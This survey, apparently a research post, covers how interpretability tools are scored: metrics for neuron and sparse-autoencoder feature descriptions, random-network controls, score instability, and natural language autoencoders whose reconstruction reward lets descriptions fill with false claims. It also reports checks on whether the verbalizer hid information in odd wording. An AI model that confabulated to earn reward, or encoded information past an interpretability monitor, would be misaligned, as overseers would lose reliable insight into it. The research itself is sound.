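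*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers took 300 neurons from the best-scoring 0.6%, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fit the description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

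Neurons activated in only 64% of the cases their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons activated. The average F1 score was 0.56. A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The test is strict because it counted any activation above zero, while simulation gives more weight to strong activations. But weak activations don't explain some of the errors, such as the neuron's failure to activate on "Thursday".

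Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed the score on five excerpts with the highest activations and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. So the description will nearly always get a perfect score, though it is wrong about one of its two years.

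Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons as described. For a neuron said to track years, a researcher can give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for another year, and see whether the answer changes to match. Tests of this kind showed little or no sign that the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied.

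### The "pets" neuron and two tests for metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that almost all published ways of scoring these descriptions fit one framework. An evaluator makes two lists of numbers from a set of inputs. The first, *a*, holds the unit's activation on each input. The second, *c*, records whether the description applies to each input, according to people, an existing data set or a language model. The score is a formula that compares *a* with *c*. For simulation, *c* holds the scorer's predictions and the formula is a correlation.

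One example has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the three pets, so its activations are *a* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Recall here is the share of active pictures that the description covers, and precision is the share of covered pictures that are active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that are both active and covered, divided by the number that are active, covered or both.

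| Description | *c* | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" get the same recall, and "pet" and "dog" get the same precision. Only IoU scores "pet" above both alternatives. Many studies have shown people a neuron's top images and asked whether the description fits them, which measures only recall.

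Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that any metric should pass. Both start with the correct labels for a unit. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the description were too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in each test, both on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match their labels perfectly.

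The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
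| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |

Only the last five passed, out of 18 metrics. Correlation passes when the inputs are sampled uniformly but fails when half of them are the unit's top inputs, as they were when OpenAI computed its simulation scores.

Most failures come from units that are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, and its description covers those excerpts plus an equal number of inactive ones. The IoU is 0.5 because the feature is active in only half of the excerpts covered. But the AUC is 0.9995, because the wrongly covered excerpts are a tiny fraction of all the inactive ones.

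The usual form of detection has the same problem. Paulo and colleagues point out that it tests precision as well as recall because the scorer also gets inactive excerpts, but this is true only if some of those excerpts fit the description. About the description just mentioned, 95% of test sets with 50 random inactive excerpts would contain none that fit it, so a description twice as broad as it should be would usually lose no points.

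In a second check, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They scored correct and incorrect descriptions of each unit and measured how well each metric ranked the correct ones first, on a scale where guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Correlation did best, at 0.88, and recall got 0.67. Correlation got only 0.66 when it was computed on the inputs that activated the unit most plus random ones, so the choice of inputs mattered as much as the formula.

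Precision failed the first pair of tests but did nearly as well here as F1 and IoU, at 0.80 against 0.81. Cosine similarity passed both checks, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the two label tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

A metric that passes the tests can still give bad results if the labels in *c* are wrong. Suppose the description of the rare feature above is exactly right, but the scorer wrongly applies it to 1% of the inactive excerpts. There are then about ten false positives for each truly active excerpt, and the IoU falls from 1 to 0.09. Balanced samples are convenient because they hide such errors, but they also hide the fact that a description is too broad.

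### Feature absorption

SAE training can itself produce features whose natural description is too broad. An SAE learns to minimize

E[ |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σ*z*ⱼ ]

where **x** is an activation, **x̂** is its reconstruction and *z*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*. The second term is a penalty that keeps most features switched off.

Suppose a network represents "boat" and "ferry" with perpendicular directions **b** and **f**, each of length 1. The activation is **b** for the word "yacht" and **b** + **f** for "ferry", because a ferry is also a boat. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. Both features would then be active on "ferry" with strength 1, and the penalty would be 2λ.

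The penalty is lower if the ferry feature points along (**b** + **f**)/√2, with a strength of √2 on "ferry", and the boat feature stays off. The reconstruction is just as exact, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Nothing changes for "yacht". Training therefore favors a boat feature that is active on every boat except ferries, because the ferry feature has absorbed the boat direction. Training also favors this solution in SAEs that limit the number of active features, since it uses one feature on "ferry" instead of two.

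Researchers call this feature absorption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) lists it among several known ways SAEs learn distorted features. The boat feature's top excerpts mention yachts, canoes and trawlers, so a language model that reads them will reasonably write "boats". Random inactive excerpts seldom mention ferries, so the description will probably pass detection too. But an archive that used the feature to find articles about boats would miss its article about the ferry accident.

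Drawing more excerpts in which the feature is active wouldn't reveal the gap, because none of them would be about a ferry. Huang and colleagues' method could find it, since the method starts from the description and generates cases that should fit. This would work only if "ferry" were among the 20 or so words that the model lists.

### Ratings of more than the top images

People can supply the labels in place of a language model, but labelling every input is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, estimates that having three people check one description against every image in a standard test set would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but probably contains no examples of a rare concept.

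The researchers instead chose images likely to affect the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and predictions from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They weighted each image to correct for its higher chance of selection, much as Egami and colleagues' method does for text labels. This method needed about a thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

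Raters also made errors, mislabelling about 13% of the images in a trial on five neurons. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a rater with that error rate would wrongly mark about 130 images as lizards for each real one. The researchers therefore combined each image's ratings with a prior probability that the concept was present, either a fixed 1% or SigLIP's estimate.

The main study tested descriptions from five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, at a total cost of $720. The average correlations between description and activation ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Even 0.19 is low, since it accounts for under 4% of the variation in activation. Two newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those methods focus on the images that activate a neuron most and write descriptions that are too specific.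 The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations.

That method had also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, which may have given it an advantage when SigLIP supplied the prior. It still came first with the fixed prior, but by a smaller margin. Bad descriptions are only one reason the correlations are low. Some rater errors remain, and a single concept can't cover a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The researchers expect methods based on top examples to work better on SAE features.

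### Networks that have learned nothing

A high score is more informative if we know what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained SAEs on models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and computed fuzzing scores for the descriptions.

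In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and for the largest model their curves overlapped. The gap was wider for small models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores did separate trained networks from random ones.

Another control used a trained network but replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise, so no word had a consistent representation. Fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore depend on some real structure, which in the random networks probably comes from the text. A random network still represents the word "return" similarly each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. "The word 'return'" correctly describes that feature, even though the network has learned nothing about returning.

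Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve the sparse structure of language or even amplify it, and they show with toy models that both are possible. If so, the SAE is finding structure that is there and the description of it is accurate, but a high average score is not evidence that the features reflect something the network learned.

A different measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them. In trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower, with features active on one or a few tokens, and it did not increase with depth in the same way. Entropy adds information that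 the description score lacks, but it is an indirect measure of abstraction, since a feature that responds to unrelated words would also score high.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder stores the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They fixed the encoder's directions at their random starting values in one version and the decoder's in another. In a third version, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could change, but their cosine similarity with their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or above.

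Korznikov and colleagues described 200 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by detection, using 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts per feature. For one common SAE design, the descriptions averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (0.87 in the paper's abstract). They conclude that a good score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The soft-frozen SAE is a weak control for description scores. These scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and this SAE's encoder was free to learn. Its decoder wasn't very random either. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

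The version with a random encoder is the more relevant control, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. That is still a lot for an encoder whose random directions never changed. It probably happened because the language model's activations are already organized by meaning, so many directions through them correspond to some theme. The same explanation likely applies to Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions.

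The partly random SAEs also did nearly as well as the fully trained ones on two tests that don't use descriptions: finding concepts with single features and editing facts. The average gaps were small, but the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first test and 20 of 30 on the second. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

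### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 features to match. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

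With equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. A design can therefore reconstruct well whether it finds nearly all of the true features or almost none. The artificial features were active independently, unlike concepts in language, so the percentages may not carry over to real models. TopK's advantage apparently didn't carry over, since partly random versions of it remained competitive on real activations.

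*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used larger artificial data sets, in which features are correlated and form hierarchies, and found the same disconnect between reconstruction and the quality of the features. A more flexible design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true ones. Even accurate descriptions of such an SAE's features will therefore describe the wrong features.

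### How repeatable the scores are

Developers use scores to choose between SAE designs, and the differences are often small. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the evaluations in SAEBench, a standard suite for comparing SAEs. One is a description score similar to detection. Over five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds, this score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Two SAEs scored once each would therefore have to differ by about 0.016 before a developer could be confident that the difference wasn't noise.

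This is fairly good, but the score was less useful for the choices developers usually face. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics differed clearly more between variants than between training runs of the same variant, and the description score wasn't one of them.

Chanin also compared several scores with the ground truth on synthetic data. Two scores that measure the effects of switching features off failed badly. One ranked an SAE with perfect features below 11 of 35 trained ones, and under some settings both scores fell as training went on. Chanin couldn't test the description score this way, because synthetic features have no meaning for a language model to describe. The description score's low noise shows only that its averages are consistent.

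Scores for individual features can be much less stable than the averages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one step of the procedure at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of excerpts, the model that wrote the description, or the wording of the description. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

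ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature)]

which is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the differences between features are no more than noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for the larger model Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
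| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable overall. Fuzzing had low stability everywhere, even when only the wording changed. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did, for every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, which excerpts were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE design for less than 7%.

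Chanin's low noise is compatible with these low ICCs because averaging over many features reduces noise. If each feature's score moves by 0.1 from one run to the next, independently of the others, the average over 250 features moves by only about 0.006. van der Ben and colleagues also found that mean detection scores for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. But when the excerpts were redrawn, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance, or less.

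Part of the instability may come from the study's small samples. Each collection had 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used, so it contained few excerpts in which a rarely active feature was active. A low ICC can also mean that all the features are described about equally well. A feature's score can also rightly differ between texts, since a feature that responds to legal terms may hardly be active in computer code, but this doesn't easily explain why the top features also changed between two collections of general web text.

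The descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing descriptions can't show whether a score is stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends redrawing the excerpts and scoring the same features again, because this takes few resources and often reveals the most instability. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* scores features without first writing descriptions, so a badly worded description can't lower a feature's score.

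In their controls, Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 features, which can be steady even though fuzzing is unreliable for any one feature. Someone who wants to monitor a single feature, such as one described as "refusal", can't rely on averaging and would need to score it on several draws and also test it on refusals chosen without looking at whether the feature was active.

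## Experiments with descriptions trained to reconstruct activations

A feature description is scored after a language model has written it, but in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) the score is also the training signal. The verbalizer's reward increases the more closely the reconstructor recovers the activation from the verbalizer's text. Experiments with NLAs can therefore show how optimization affects descriptions, as the experiments with CIDEr and CLIPScore did for captions.

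### How the training works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the language model they want to study. They leave one unchanged and record its activations at a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They prompt the second copy, the verbalizer, to describe a vector, with the activation replacing one of the prompt's tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the recorded one. It takes the description as input and converts its own final activation into an estimate of the original.

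Training minimizes the average squared distance between the activation **h** and the reconstruction **ĥ**:

loss = E |**h** − **ĥ**|²

With **h̄** as the average activation, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

FVE = 1 − E |**h** − **ĥ**|² / E |**h** − **h̄**|²

The researchers scale every activation to length 1. Suppose that always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.64 and the NLA's error is 0.16. Then the FVE is 0.75, and a typical reconstruction of length 1 points about 23 degrees away from the original.

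A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training, known as a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. One text, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's answer included that the dynasty's name needed completing and that the style was a formal historical chronicle. They trained the verbalizer to produce such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

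Claude never received the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer on the reconstruction score instead of the summaries. For open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, the descriptions in some runs became garbled even though the FVE rose. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

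### Why the loss does not require true statements

The loss compares two vectors and doesn't measure whether the text is true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "ferry" for activations about ferries and "lighthouse" for activations about lighthouses. If it swapped the two words everywhere and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the reconstructions and the loss would stay the same, but the descriptions would be false. Any other change of wording that the reconstructor can undo would also leave the loss unchanged.

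*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. An archive's catalogue number similarly identifies a photograph without describing what it shows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) adds that training never requires a description to rule out a false alternative.

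Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that are independent of the explanation. In earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers thought the model found the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing "Texas". When they replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the explanation had been wrong, this test could have shown it. Such tests take a lot of work for each prompt, so a method that writes its own explanations is attractive.

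Two features of an NLA's training still favour ordinary, true English. The KL penalty discourages strange wording. The reconstructor also starts as a copy of the model under study, which already has ferry-related activations when it reads about ferries, so a true description is an easy starting point. But the reward depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original activation, and calling a ferry a "trawler" may score nearly as well as calling it a "ferry".

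### What Anthropic measured during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

To find out whether the descriptions also became more informative, the researchers used five settings in which they could predict what an activation should contain, and checked whether the descriptions revealed it. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can show progress within a training run but not that NLAs reveal anything the text doesn't.

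The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, but it did best on four of the five tests. Although the comparison is imperfect because the NLAs describe different models, it suggests that FVE is a poor way to choose between NLAs for different models.

The researchers also looked for ways in which the text might be getting worse:

- **Hidden codes.** Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, and the loss didn't grow with training. The verbalizer was probably not passing much information through odd wording.
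- **Writing quality.** This declined steadily. The reward used a logarithm of the error, and informal experiments without the logarithm gave much better writing at the same FVE, so some of the decline may be avoidable.
- **False claims.** Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and checked them against the text. A substantial share were false, and the share stayed roughly flat during training.

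Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, a description might get the subject right but name a source that the text never mentions. In another example from Anthropic, the description of a short rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the rhyme. The company therefore reads descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens are more likely to be true.

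The flat rate was a little surprising. Deleting a single true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, so one might have expected training to favor true claims.

### Starting from false summaries

If the loss doesn't require truth, the truth in NLA descriptions may come from the summaries in the warm start. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that tested this by changing Claude's summaries and keeping the rest of the training the same. The experimenters trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with code released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and a fifth as many documents.

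The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with it, but the sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. Next, the researchers had Claude work a love of Carthage into the content of the summaries, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. By the end of training, two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, and neither praised it.

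This is good news for NLAs, but the length limit explains it. Descriptions could be at most 150 tokens, and praise of Carthage takes up space without helping to tell one activation from another. Training for reconstruction removes useless text, but it may not remove false text.

In one version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. The experimenters then had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because nobody could check whether it was true of the activation.

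| Summaries in the warm start | FVE from Claude's summaries, after the warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

False summaries made reconstruction much worse at first, but reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal one, as measured by FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA also lost almost two-thirds of its plausible claims as its reconstructions improved.

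The experimenters offer two hypotheses for why such false text reconstructs activations so well. The first is that a few true details account for most of the accuracy. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the descriptions usually did too. For a text that broke off at "manual exer", both NLAs quoted "exer" and mentioned exercise, but got nearly everything else wrong. Earlier work had found that deleting a description's last paragraph, which covers the final token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other paragraphs barely affected it. An NLA that the experimenters trained only on the last paragraphs of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67.

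The other hypothesis is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim for texts about cooking and another for texts about law, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the claim. Both hypotheses could be right. The first has more direct evidence, and if it is right, FVE largely measures how well a description identifies the last few words, which a reader can already look up.

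The experiment shows that descriptions can reach an FVE near 0.7 while making almost no true claims. It can't show how much a larger model's descriptions depend on the warm start, because it used one small model with little training data, and even the normal NLA's descriptions were mostly wrong.

### Judging usefulness, truth and writing separately

Lek and colleagues studied more models and measured three qualities that a single score would combine. They had the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge all three, but gave it different information for each.

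To measure usefulness, the judge received only the description. It answered questions about the source text, such as its topic, tense or language, and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. It also predicted whether the model under study had answered a user, refused, or asked for clarification. To measure source support, the judge received both the description and the text, split the description into claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The "assertion risk" is the share of claims marked contradicted or unsupported. To measure writing quality, the judge again received only the description and counted defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition.

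A single sentence can be false and badly written but still informative. One source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text was giving someone's real name.

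Lek and colleagues first tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The judge, given only the NLAs' descriptions, answered 79–86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the right continuation 97–99% of the time. But 76–93% of the assertions in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted, and these assertions made up more than half of the text.

The judge might score well on such questions with only a rough idea of the topic, so Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that gave different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" They measured the probability that the judge assigned to the correct answer after reading a description of the right text, and again after reading a description of the other text. After the warm start, the first probability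 was typically about 2 to 3 times the second, depending on the model. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, it was 3 to 11 times the second. The descriptions had therefore become more specific in a way that a reader could use.

To follow the other two qualities during training, Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-8B with the original recipe. They combined assertion risk *R* and writing defects *D* into a "confabulation index":

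index = ½ (*R* / *R*₀ + *D* / *D*₀)

*R*₀ and *D*₀ are the values after the warm start. The index rose with the FVE, and their correlation was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The index also depends heavily on writing defects. If assertion risk rose from 73% to 84% and writing defects rose from 0.7 to 1.6 per description, roughly as they did in the study, the index would rise from 1 to 1.72. Writing defects would account for about nine-tenths of that increase. False claims did become more common, but by much less than the word "confabulation" in the index's name suggests.

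### Information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues also proved in a few lines that the loss does not account for some useful information, even when the reconstructor is perfect.

Let **h** be an activation and **u** the reconstructor's guess, both of length 1. The squared distance between them is

|**h** − **u**|² = |**h**|² + |**u**|² − 2 **h**·**u** = 2 − 2 **h**·**u**

Many activations may lead to the same description *z*. Let **μ** be the average of those activations. The expected loss for the guess **u** is then 2 − 2 **μ**·**u**. It is smallest when **u** points in the same direction as **μ**, which makes **μ**·**u** equal to the length of **μ**:

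lowest expected loss = 2 − 2 |**μ**|

So the best possible score depends only on the length of the average. A more informative description that leaves the average unchanged gains nothing.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The four directions average to zero, so the lowest possible loss is 2. The description "horizontal" gives one bit of information by ruling out two of the directions, but right and left also average to zero, so the lowest loss is still 2. The description "right or up" also gives one bit, but the average of its two directions is (½, ½), which has length 0.71, so the lowest loss falls to 0.59.

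The example is artificial, and Lek and colleagues don't measure how much information real NLAs lose this way. The activations that fit a real description may rarely cancel out so neatly. The result also concerns true information that goes unrewarded, not false information that is rewarded. Lek and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the false claims, which is that reconstruction rewards any wording that helps recover the activation, whether or not the source supports it.

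### What Flow-NLA changes

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task to reward descriptions that include the missing information. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. A description now helps if it rules out possible original activations that the noisy copy doesn't.

In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and noise 0.6 times as strong as the signal moves it to (0.55, 0.5). From the noisy copy alone, the chance of "right" is 51% and the chance of "up" is 44%, so the best estimate lies between the two and has a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out "up" and raises the chance of "right" to about 96%, which reduces the error to 0.01. Flow-NLA adds up such errors over many noise levels, because the description is unnecessary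 when the copy is nearly clean, and the original problem returns when the copy is nearly pure noise.

The table compares the released NLAs, the new NLAs trained with the original recipe, and Flow-NLA. "False or unsupported text" is the share of the description's tokens that are in false or unsupported claims.

| Model | Training | Classification accuracy | Assertion risk | False or unsupported text | Writing defects per description |
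|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% | 2.45 |
| | Original recipe | 79.7% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% | 1.78 |
| | Original recipe | 84.2% | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-8B | Original recipe | 77.5% | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
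| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the others for classification, contained fewer false claims, and were better written. For predicting the model's behavior, Flow-NLA did better than the original recipe on Gemma and worse on the other two models.

Most of the improvement came from keeping the descriptions from getting worse during training. Late in training, Flow-NLA's assertion risk was near or below its level after the warm start, whereas with the original recipe it had risen by up to 11 percentage points. Between 61% and 73% of Flow-NLA's assertions were still unsupported or contradicted. The method keeps the warm start and the KL penalty. Its reward still doesn't compare descriptions with the source text, so a false claim that helps remove noise earns a reward. Lek and colleagues considered rewarding agreement with the source,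 but worried that this would make the descriptions less faithful to what the activation alone contains.

It isn't clear that removing the blind spot caused the improvement. Flow-NLA also scored descriptions with a running average of past reconstructors instead of the latest one, and Lek and colleagues mention other technical differences that limit what they can attribute to the new objective. An experiment that changed only the reward would settle this.

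One of their failed attempts gives another reason not to rely on FVE. It used an earlier reward that also took into account the whole range of activations that might fit a description. FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but the reconstructor's samples became too similar to one another. Its average guess was improving while it got worse at representing the range, and FVE couldn't reveal this because it measures only the average guess.

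### Does training increase confabulation?

The studies all found that better reconstruction under the original recipe doesn't make normally trained NLAs more truthful, but their results differ on whether it makes them less truthful.

| Study | Models described | Judge | False or unsupported claims during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Roughly flat |
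| Initialization experiment, normal summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Rose from 79% to 92% |
| Lek and colleagues, original recipe | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Rose, by up to 11 points |

Model size is one possible reason. The verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes, so the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 is much more capable than the one for Qwen2.5-7B. Among the released NLAs, assertion risk was about 76% for the two largest models and 93% for the smallest. According to the write-up of the initialization experiments, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than the 0.70 of the far less accurate NLA trained in those experiments.

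But size can't explain all the variation in assertion risk. Lek and colleagues' own NLA for Qwen and the released one had similar FVEs, yet the same judge put their assertion risks at 84% and 93%. Two differences in training might contribute to this gap. The warm-start summaries came from different models, and the released NLA was also trained on chats.

The judges also followed different rules. In the initialization experiment, the judge gave nonsensical claims a score of zero, so worse writing would have lowered the share of plausible claims even if the verbalizer had invented nothing new. Lek and colleagues counted writing defects separately, so the rise they found in assertion risk is better evidence of a real increase. Their judge skipped predictions about the upcoming text. These are common in NLA descriptions, and another judge might count them as claims.

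A third possibility is that the mix of claims changes. Suppose 64% of an NLA's claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details are true throughout training. If details grow from half of the claims to four-fifths, the share of true claims falls from 44% to 32%. The descriptions would become less accurate overall but more specific, which fits Lek and colleagues' finding that descriptions became better at separating similar texts. Researchers could test this by reporting claims about themes and details separately at each stage of training. Having all three judges score the same descriptions would show how much of the disagreement is due to the judges.

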